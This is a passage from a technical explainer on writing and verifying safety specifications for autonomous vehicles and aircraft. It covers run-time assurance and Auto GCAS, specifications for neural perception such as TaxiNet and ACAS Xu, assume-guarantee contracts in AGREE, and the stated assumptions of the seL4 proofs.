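| Passive friendly safety | It is also careful to leave others room to stop | Obstacles also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |

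A fourth version, passive orientation safety, is for robots whose sensors do not cover every direction. For example, it makes the robot responsible for collisions at its front and sides but not for those from behind.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these properties. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that a safe robot can reach its waypoints and get through intersections. They wrote the speeds and braking limits as symbols, so one proof covers every robot that fits the model.

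This approach helps anyone who has to write a specification, but it has a risk. "Stationary at any collision" is easy to prove partly because it leaves other people to deal with the remaining danger. A reader who sees "verified collision avoidance" should find out which property the proof covers and imagine the worst robot that satisfies it, as McLean did with System Z.

### Run-time assurance

An envelope is of little use if nobody can prove that the controller stays inside it. Such a proof is very difficult for a large neural network and impossible for a human pilot. Run-time assurance avoids the need for it by having a monitor hand control to a trusted backup when the main controller is about to leave the envelope. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, and can then replace the main controller without repeating the verification.

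In one version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the vehicle never needs a map of the whole envelope. At each time step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the vehicle would reach under this command.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup maneuver, and checks that the vehicle avoids danger throughout and ends somewhere safe, such as at rest. An airplane cannot stop in the air, so its maneuver might end in a circle over clear ground.
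4. If the check succeeds, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The car from the earlier example is 26 meters from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². The main controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. This would leave the car 24.99 meters from the wall at 10.2 m/s. It would then need 26.01 meters to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. The car can still brake in time because the monitor checked that it could before accepting the previous command. By induction, the vehicle always has a safe option, provided it starts with one.

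The simulation has to be accurate, and small errors grow as the maneuver gets longer. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### "Do no harm" in the Air Force's ground collision system

The best-known example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the program to a Pentagon directive to prevent the leading causes of accidents, one of which was flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force began fielding the system in the fall of 2014. Auto GCAS combines a digital map of the terrain with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The pilot is the main controller, but if the predicted recovery path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain,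 the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. These are the developer's own figures, and each save rests on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The stronger evidence is that F-16s had no accidents of the kind the system is meant to prevent in more than eight years after installation, according to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which comes from a Federal Aviation Administration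 effort to build open-source versions of the system.

The system has three top-level requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

"Harm" here means harm that the system itself causes, not a crash that it fails to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the detailed requirements under this heading. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. It must not start during aerial refueling, when the aircraft is too slow, when the angle of attack is too high, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If Auto GCAS cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull an inverted aircraft into the ground. The system still meets its first requirement if the pilot passes out at that moment and gets no help.

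*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* confirms that the second requirement also ranks above preventing collisions. It ranks higher because pilots switch off a system that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably be enough to make pilots do so.

In 1995, researchers ran an experiment to find out what pilots would count as interference. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated their anxiety and the timing. The researchers measured "time available", the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have acted before that point, so a recovery the system starts with less time remaining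 does not count as a nuisance. Engineers rarely get a number in a specification by measuring what people want, as they did here. However, this number reflects the judgment of military pilots and might not suit anyone else.

### Measuring harm from a safety system

The Air Force's requirements say what harm is mainly by listing situations to avoid. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, tried to measure it for small civilian airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration paid for their report but has not adopted it as policy. They define a violation of "do no harm" as behavior that creates a risk of collision where there was none. Borrowing from systems that keep aircraft away from each other, such as ACAS X, they use a risk ratio:

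risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it.

The ratio is the number of collisions with the system in use divided by the number that would happen without it, so a value below 1 is an improvement. (One sentence of the report inverts the fraction, but the formula and explanation use this version.) The collisions with the system in use are those it was never designed to prevent, those it tried and failed to prevent, and those it caused. If there are 10, 5 and 2 of these, and 100 collisions would happen without the system, the ratio is 0.17.

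The ratio alone would not distinguish a system that caused 2 collisions from one that caused 7 and never failed in an attempted rescue. LeClair and colleagues therefore propose separate limits. The probability of failing to clear the terrain may be up to 10⁻³ per flight hour, but the probability of creating a collision risk may be only 10⁻⁴ near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route. The limits on causing harm are thus 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit on failing to help. LeClair and colleagues regard the two kinds of failure as different in principle, and cite the 737 MAX as proof that preventing some collisions does not excuse causing others.

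Their flight tests lasted 61.3 hours, far too little to show a rate of one in 100,000 hours. They accept that flight tests cannot demonstrate such a rate and call for large numbers of randomized simulations, which would depend on realistic models of pilots, terrain data and sensor faults.

### What an envelope leaves out

Hobbs and colleagues first define safety broadly as freedom from unacceptable losses, including injury, pollution and property damage. For the calculations, they replace this definition with inequalities on the state variables, which omit any hazard that has no variable. The envelope for the car and the wall includes only distance and speed, so a car that stops a centimeter short of the wall is classified as safe even if another car is close behind. A ground collision avoidance system that models only terrain may pull up into another aircraft. The Air Force has worked on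 an integrated system that covers both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues report that integration greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are cheaper, but they can conflict, for example if the only quick way to avoid the ground crosses a geofence.

The avoidance maneuver can also cause harm. A 5 g pull is acceptable for a fighter pilot in a harness but would injure airline passengers who were out of their seats. An F-16 that pulled up suddenly during refueling could destroy the tanker. The equations for ground collision don't cover this danger, so engineers had to think of refueling and add it to the list. The risk ratio also leaves out the injured passengers, because it counts only collisions.

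An envelope also does not rank the outcomes outside it. Once the car can no longer stop in time, hitting the wall at 5 m/s and at 20 m/s both count simply as violations. Hobbs and colleagues note that steering back toward the safe set is not always the best response at that point, and mention a method that minimizes damage when a collision is inevitable. To use it, somebody first has to write a function that scores how bad each kind of damage is.

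## Specifying what a learned component must do

A safety envelope is written in terms of distances and speeds, but many vehicles estimate these from camera images with a trained neural network. To prove such a network correct, somebody would have to define the right answer for every image the camera could produce. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gives the example of a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Developers can label the images they train it on, but nobody has a formula over pixel values that picks out every image containing a person.

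*VERIFAI* (2019) calls it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write a formal specification of perception, the part of a system that turns sensor readings into facts about its surroundings. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still cites the lack of specifications for learned components as a reason the safety of systems containing them is hard to analyze.

### Three substitutes

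According to DARPA's 2017 slides for Assured Autonomy, its program on learned components, engineers could already show that an electronic brake worked by a driver was safe, but they could not do the same for automatic braking that relied on a trained vision network. The slides' example platform was an uncrewed ship, whose safety claims came from the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Those rules gave the designers a written requirement for the ship but not for its vision network, which still had to recognize other vessels and infer how they would behave under the rules.

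The program and related research used three substitutes for the missing specification:

- Whole-vehicle properties say where the vehicle may go and leave the network's individual answers unspecified. Seshia and colleagues recommended this approach.
- Input-output rules say which answers are acceptable in a given situation. They suit networks that have only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning.
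- Robustness requires that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, similarly separates learned systems that have a mathematical specification, such as aircraft collision avoidance, from those that have none, whose robustness engineers can still analyze. He adds that a simulator can sometimes serve as the specification, since its developers know what they put in each scene.

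### TaxiNet and the 1.5-meter bound

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the program's first demonstrations, which used a taxiing aircraft, an Army ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. In a live test, safety software added to Boeing's experimental taxiing system steered the aircraft around an obstacle and stopped it when something obscured the camera.

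*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies an early version of the system, called TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing points forward along the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A conventional, hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer.

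Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. If e is the aircraft's offset to the left or right, this is

□(|e| ≤ 1.5),

where □ means "at every time from now on". (The published formula has no absolute-value signs. If offsets to one side count as negative, that version would accept an aircraft 10 meters off on that side.) The requirement does not mention images. Checking it takes only the aircraft's true position, which a simulator always knows.

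Fremont and colleagues report that Boeing supplied the 1.5 meters, but not how Boeing arrived at it. With made-up numbers, one could derive such a bound by starting with a pavement edge 7.5 meters from the centerline, then subtracting 3 meters for the distance from the aircraft's middle to its outer wheel and another 3 meters as a margin. Anyone who receives a bound like this should ask for the calculation, because it shows which aircraft and pavement the bound applies to. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also analyzes TaxiNet, but counts a position as an error only if the aircraft is more than 8 meters off the centerline or more than 35 degrees off its heading. An aircraft 5 meters off the centerline would fail Boeing's requirement but pass this one.

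### What VerifAI found and changed

VerifAI is a toolkit that searches for situations in which a system violates its specification. It finds failures by simulation and does not prove that there are none. Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle, and ran over 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each. Since the aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the centerline, they weakened the requirement to

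◇[0,10] □(|e| ≤ 1.5),

which means that within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 meters of the centerline and then stay there. This formula places no limit on the first 10 seconds, so an aircraft could run off the runway, return in time and still pass. A second clause, requiring the aircraft to stay on the runway throughout, would close the gap. The team did count runway departures separately.

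TaxiNet met the weakened requirement in only 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off completely about 1,450 meters down the runway, where an intersecting runway hides the markings. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the images were bright. At those times the aircraft's shadow moved across the images, and the fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator.

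To find out which component was at fault, the team repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network. The team did not need to define the right answer for an arbitrary image, because the simulator supplied the true position and angle for each image it drew.

They then left the requirement alone and changed the training images:

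| Version of the network | Met the weakened requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Even the last version usually strayed several meters at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. A team led by Collins Aerospace instead used run-time assurance on Boeing's taxiing platform to intervene when a learned component had a simulated defect.

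### Proofs that depend on a model of the camera

To prove a property of the whole vehicle, engineers have to account for every image the camera might take at every position. They usually replace the camera with a generative model, a second network that generates an image from the vehicle's position and a few other numbers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett write in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that verification of vision-based systems "remains largely open", and that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful.

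In earlier image models, the extra numbers were random noise with no physical meaning, so nobody could say which conditions a proof covered. Akinwande and colleagues use physical quantities such as lighting instead. A specification can then require the vehicle to stop in time for every light level in a stated range. They tried their method on a simulated emergency-braking system. With grayscale images, it settled the whole range of starting states, 38% of which an earlier verifier had left undecided. With color images, it settled more than 80% of the range. A settled state may be one from which the vehicle crashes, so these figures don't measure the vehicle's safety.

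TaxiNet's shadow shows how such a proof could mislead. If the image model had learned only from cloudy days, engineers might correctly prove that the aircraft stays near the centerline, but the real aircraft could still drift away from it on a sunny day. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore combines the proof with validation in the environment where the system will operate. Other researchers assume a limit on the network's error, which is a type of contract, but *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that they can only check from data whether the real network stays within that limit.

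### Robustness to small changes

In the usual notation, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a specification for a network N is a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. Robustness at a reference input x₀ is the special case

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε → label(N(x)) = label(N(x₀)).

Local robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same as long as no input value changes by more than ε. Developers can write this condition for any classifier without knowing anything about its task. It is useful against sensor noise and against attackers who make tiny changes to an image to fool the network.

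A network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust. A network can also be robustly wrong, because the robustness formula requires only that similar inputs get the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. No useful network can be robust everywhere, since two nearly identical inputs must get different answers at the boundary between "turn" and "do not turn".

The changes that matter in practice may also be larger than the formula allows. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02. A shadow that darkens the pavement from 0.7 to 0.4 changes those pixels by 0.3, which is 15 times the limit, so a proof of robustness would not cover a shadow like TaxiNet's.

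Somebody also has to choose ε. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested one collision-avoidance network at five arbitrary inputs. At one input, the network's answer was stable for changes of up to 0.025 but not for changes of 0.05, while at others it was stable for larger changes. The paper concluded that engineers would have to set ε separately for each input.

### Safe regions for collision avoidance

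The Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots and drones how to avoid other aircraft. The designers started from an event to prevent, the near mid-air collision, in which another aircraft enters a cylinder around one's own. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses a version of this definition with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. The designers then optimized the system to make such events rare without issuing too many unnecessary alerts. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the system scores every possible advisory in each situation and issues the one with the best score.

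In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used the collision cylinder to derive when an advisory to climb or descend is safe. Let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft and h the vertical distance, and let the cylinder have radius r_p and half-height h_p. In simplified form, an advisory is safe if, on the path that results from following it,

∀t ≥ 0 (|r(t)| ≤ r_p → |h(t)| > h_p).

In a made-up example, the cylinder has a radius of 500 feet and a half-height of 100 feet. An intruder at the same altitude is 5,500 feet away and closing at 500 feet per second, so it reaches the cylinder's radius in 10 seconds. A pilot who starts to climb at 25 feet per second after a 5-second delay is 125 feet higher by then, which is more than the half-height. After a 7-second delay, the pilot is only 75 feet higher. The advisory is therefore safe only if the pilot responds in less than 6 seconds.

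The states in which an advisory is safe form its safe region, L. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the main theorem in the form

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

In each round, the system either issues an advisory that passes the test L or keeps the current one, the aircraft accelerates accordingly, and both aircraft move. The asterisk allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that "no collision" holds however the rounds turn out. The theorem assumes, among other things, a limit on the pilot's reaction time. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the theorem models the encounter in a vertical plane and that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

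A safe region is an unusually good input-output rule because it follows from the collision cylinder and the equations of motion. Engineers could apply it to any controller, including a neural network, by checking that the controller never issues an advisory outside that advisory's safe region.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. An early prototype stored its scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until vertical separation runs out determine which network the system uses. That network scores five options, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict" (no turn needed),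 and in this version the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex, their verification program:

| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores no more than 1,500 | Held for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Failed for 35 of 36 networks |
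| 3, 4 | If the intruder is close and directly ahead, the network does not choose "clear of conflict" | Held for all 42 networks tested |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | In one particular region, the network gives the expected advisory | Held for the one network tested in each case |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Undecided |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or chooses "clear of conflict" | Failed |

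The properties came from expectations about sensible behavior, such as no unnecessary turns and no patches of inconsistent advice. In places the original table served as a reference, as a source program does for a compiler. On the input that violated property 8, the network's advice differed from the table's, and the team planned to retrain the network. After property 2 failed, they decided the behavior was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their last advisory. The tool's capabilities also limited the properties. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) restricts them to linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, which cannot describe what happens after the aircraft turns.

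Satisfying a rule of this kind may do little to prevent a collision, as Property 3 shows. It requires the network to issue an alert when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly head-on, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. They close at over 1,900 feet per second, so they are within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft about 12 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is inevitable whatever the network advises. The property does not cover earlier moments, when a turn could still help.

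### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran asked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice actually avoids collisions. This is a closed-loop question, because each turn changes what the network receives next. They made the conditions ideal: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backward from the collisions:

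1. Divide all the near mid-air collision states into small boxes. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each box and each advisory, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, a complete encounter leads to a near collision.

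They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network so that step 3 had a finite number of cases. When they found an unsafe encounter, they replayed it without rounding to see whether the original networks failed too.

They usually found a failure in under a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which began to turn as soon as the system became active but could not get clear. In a more worrying failure, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

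Random testing would probably have missed some of these failures. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 unsafe encounters, or about one for every 21 million runs.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide cylinder in half a second, between checks. The failures are stronger evidence than the proof because they occurred in the original networks under favorable conditions. But those networks were a compressed early prototype, so the failures do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

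### When a substitute is acceptable

These networks became a standard test for verification tools, and a property reused this way can lose its connection to its original purpose. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes "Property P2" as a requirement that the network not choose "clear of conflict". Property 2 in the 2017 list requires only that this option not be the worst. When an intruder is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" is the sensible answer, but the 2026 wording would forbid it. The mistake may be only in the description, but readers should check the formula rather than rely on the name.

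Assured Autonomy encouraged this kind of testing, and *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a network verification competition among the program's activities. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) checks only whether an aircraft taxiing controller's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, so a network that copies the linear model would pass even if that model steers off the runway.

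*Prophecy* (2025) extracts properties from the network itself by finding patterns of internal activity that lead to each advisory. These properties can help engineers understand the network, but they describe what it does, including its mistakes. They become requirements only after somebody has compared them with what the aircraft should do.

| Substitute | Acceptable when | Sign that it has drifted from the safety goal |
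|---|---|---|
| Whole-vehicle property | Engineers can measure the outcome without relying on the network, and can trace the limit to a hazard | The limit changes between analyses without a reason, or the image model omits conditions in which the vehicle has failed |
| Input-output rules | The inputs have physical meanings, and the rules follow from the vehicle's motion or a trusted reference | Nobody can say where a region's boundaries came from, or people excuse a failed rule without rewriting it |
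| Robustness | The answer at the reference input is known to be right, and ε matches a real disturbance such as sensor noise | A network with one constant answer would pass, or the failures seen in testing involve changes larger than ε |

Robustness should only supplement the other two. Input-output rules are sufficient by themselves only if there is an argument, like the one for the climb and descent advisories, that following them prevents the collision. Otherwise, engineers can test the rules on known failures of the whole vehicle. They take an encounter that ended in a collision and check each of the network's outputs against the rules. If no output broke a rule, the rules are missing something that matters for safety.

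## Stating what is assumed about the environment

The advice to climb away from an intruding aircraft is safe only if the pilot reacts in time, and a following distance is safe only if the car in front brakes no harder than expected. No proof about the software can establish either condition. Engineers have to write such conditions down, decide who is responsible for each, and plan for what happens if one fails. The usual format is an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

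### Contracts and refinement

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definition of a contract. Let M be the set of all possible behaviors, where a behavior is a complete record of inputs and outputs over time. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of M. A component meets the contract if every one of its behaviors that is in A is also in G.

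A contract allows any behavior outside its assumptions A. Suppose the contract for a distance sensor assumes visibility of at least 100 meters and guarantees readings within 1 meter of the truth. In thick fog, the sensor may report any number without breaking its contract. The "saturated" form of a contract makes this explicit by replacing the guarantee G with G ∪ (M \ A).

For saturated contracts, C₂ refines C₁ if

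A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

The refined contract C₂ makes no assumptions beyond those of C₁ and guarantees at least as much, so a component that meets C₂ can replace one that meets C₁ without a new proof of the whole system. A sensor that is accurate to 0.5 meters in visibility down to 50 meters refines the one above. A sensor with the same accuracy only in daylight does not, because the rest of the system also relies on readings at night.

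When several components work together, their joint contract is

G = ⋂ Gᵢ and A = (⋂ Aᵢ) ∪ (M \ ⋂ Gᵢ).

The second part of A means that the outside world has to satisfy the components' assumptions only while the components meet their own guarantees. If one component's guarantee already ensures what another assumes, the outside world doesn't have to ensure it too. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) points out that some variables, such as a sensor reading passed from one component to the next, should then not appear in the contract that the user sees, and gives methods for eliminating them.

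### A braking chain in AGREE

Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment), which Fisher and colleagues list among the tools used on the HACMS quadcopter. Engineers attach contracts to the parts of an architecture model, and a model checker tests whether those contracts imply the contract of the whole. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules AGREE uses.

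Suppose a car is approaching a wall and has to stop at least 1 meter short of it. AGREE runs all components on one clock, which in this example advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Visibility is at least 100 m | Each reading is within 1 m of the true distance at some moment in the last 0.1 s |
| Controller | Readings have that accuracy and age | Within 0.1 s of a reading of 32 m or less, it sends the brake command and keeps sending it |
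| Brakes | The tires grip well enough to slow the car at 2 m/s² | Within 0.3 s of the command, the car slows at 2 m/s² or more until it stops |
| Whole car | Visibility is at least 100 m, the tires grip that well, the speed is at most 10 m/s, and the car starts at least 50 m away | The distance to the wall never falls below 1 m |

Let H(x) mean that x has been true at every step so far. AGREE then checks two things. The assumption check, for every component c, is

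H(A_car) ∧ (the other guarantees so far) → A_c,

and the system check is

H(A_car) ∧ H(G_sensor) ∧ H(G_controller) ∧ H(G_brakes) → G_car.

The assumption check succeeds because the car's own assumptions include visibility and grip, and the controller's assumption follows from the sensor's guarantee. The system check is arithmetic. Once the true distance falls to 31 meters, the sensor reports 32 meters or less within 0.1 seconds, the controller sends the command within another 0.1, and the brakes take hold within another 0.3. The car travels at most 5 meters in that half second, which leaves at least 26 meters. It needs 25 to stop, so it stops at least 1 meter from the wall.

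If the brake supplier could promise only 0.6 seconds, the car would have 23 meters left and the system check would fail. The model checker would return a run in which the car hits the wall. The engineers could then raise the controller's threshold to 35 meters or find faster brakes before anybody had built either part.

Relying on "the other guarantees so far" needs care when components form a loop. Backes and colleagues describe two components that each assume a positive input and guarantee a positive output. If each feeds the other, each assumption seems to hold because of the other's guarantee, but the argument is circular. AGREE avoids this by fixing an order for the components. A component may rely on any guarantee from previous steps, but at the current step only on guarantees from components earlier in the order.

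Backes and colleagues used AGREE on a NASA flight control system with four redundant computers. One requirement was for acceptable handling after a failure, based on pilots' ratings of how easily they can fly the aircraft. They replaced it with a requirement that the average of the four signals to each actuator stay between two limits, which they considered necessary but not sufficient for good handling. Each computer multiplies its signal by 4 divided by the number of working channels. If one computer fails and sends zero, the other three each send 4/3 of their usual signal, which leaves the average unchanged. On a laptop, the proof for the whole system took 7 seconds and the proof for one computer took 115 seconds.

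*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains that AGREE takes the contracts of the lowest-level components as true without examining how those components work. Engineers must verify these contracts some other way. The sensor's 1-meter accuracy is therefore an assumption until someone tests the sensor.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

Suppose the sensor works only at short range, and its supplier adds the assumption that the wall is never more than 40 meters away. The assumption check fails because nothing in the model ensures this. An engineer fixes the failure by copying the new assumption onto the car's own list. But that list already includes the assumption that the car starts at least 50 meters from the wall, and no run can satisfy both.

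Both checks now succeed, because an implication with a false left side is true. AGREE would report that the car always stops 1 meter short of the wall, and also that it always drives through the wall. Every guarantee holds vacuously, and the result does not show this.

The model checker can reveal the fault by searching for one run that satisfies all the assumptions together. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) calls a contract "compatible" if its assumption set is not empty. McLean's method of retrying the proof with the main condition reversed would also work.

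A single run is weak evidence, though. Suppose the offending assumption were instead that successive readings never differ by more than 0.5 meters. A slow car satisfies this, so the set is not empty. But a car at 10 m/s moves one meter per step and cannot satisfy it for long, so the proof would not cover the most important case. It is better to ask for a run that includes the danger, which here means the car approaching the wall at top speed.

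### Guarantees that no component can deliver

A proof can also be worthless because it relies on component requirements that no implementation can meet. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a class exercise in which six teams of graduate students specified the software for a simple microwave oven. The teams wrote contracts for the heating and display subsystems and used AGREE to prove three safety requirements for the oven. All six completed the proofs, but only one team had written component requirements that could be implemented.

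One team required an oven's remaining cooking time to decrease at every step while the oven is cooking. It also required the time to stay the same whenever the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a digit. These requirements contradict each other when the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody is pressing a digit.

AGREE already had a consistency check, which tests whether a component can meet all its guarantees in at least one environment. The oven passed because there is no conflict when, for example, it isn't cooking. Gacek and colleagues therefore added a stricter test called realizability. For every input the assumptions allow, the component must have some output that meets its guarantees and leaves it able to do the same for the next input, and so on forever. They had found faulty component requirements even in two of their own large projects.

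Contradictory assumptions need a separate check, because a realizability check does not catch them. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) states that a contract with assumptions A and guarantees G is realizable exactly when the formula A → G is. If A is impossible, any component satisfies that formula.

### Assumptions that nobody is responsible for

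Suppose the sensor supplier promises accuracy but sets no limit on how old a reading may be. The check of the controller's assumptions correctly fails, and the model checker produces a counterexample in which the sensor keeps reporting 60 meters while the car keeps moving.

The danger is in the repair. An engineer can make the check succeed by adding "readings are at most 0.1 seconds old" to the car's own list. That list is meant for conditions that the outside world satisfies, and nobody outside the car can make its sensor faster. AGREE cannot detect the problem, since it takes everything on the top-level list for granted. Somebody has to go through that list by hand and put a name beside each entry:

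| Assumption on the car's list | Who can keep it true |
|---|---|
| The tires grip well enough | The operator, by keeping the car off icy roads, and the mechanic who replaces worn tires |
| Visibility is at least 100 m | The operator, by deciding when the car may run |
| The speed is at most 10 m/s | A speed limiter, which then needs a contract of its own |
| Readings are at most 0.1 s old | Only the sensor supplier, so the condition belongs in the sensor's contract |

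*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments and use other outside services, similarly calls for each deployment to specify which assumptions the parties accept, who takes responsibility for those assumptions, and what happens if they fail.

Verified software can have gaps of this kind too. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, gives the example of a library that runs on the seL4 kernel. Researchers verified the library's main loop by assuming that the kernel's system calls satisfy certain formal statements. A separate proof shows that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification. Both proofs were sound, but nobody had proved that the abstract specification satisfies those statements, or that it matches the manual that programmers read. In 2026 Sison reported that the missing proofs were almost complete for a few system calls.

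### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions, which makes it a good model for anyone who has to write such a list. The current version is in seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Subject | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
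| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not otherwise affect the kernel's behavior |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and bring it into a correct initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs |
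| Direct memory access | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly |
| Information channels | The model of the hardware includes every channel through which a secret could leak |

Whoever builds a system on seL4 must ensure that some of these assumptions hold. For example, a network card with direct memory access could overwrite the kernel, so the builder has to verify the card's driver or do without the card. Other assumptions are facts about the world that the builder can only test or hope are true. The last entry, which the seL4 Foundation acknowledges is false, matters only for confidentiality, not for functional correctness or integrity.

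A real product may meet fewer of these conditions than the proofs require. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) runs its software on seL4 and lists nine assumptions of its own. According to one, the system includes unverified boot code and device drivers, and its kernel version is not the fully verified one.

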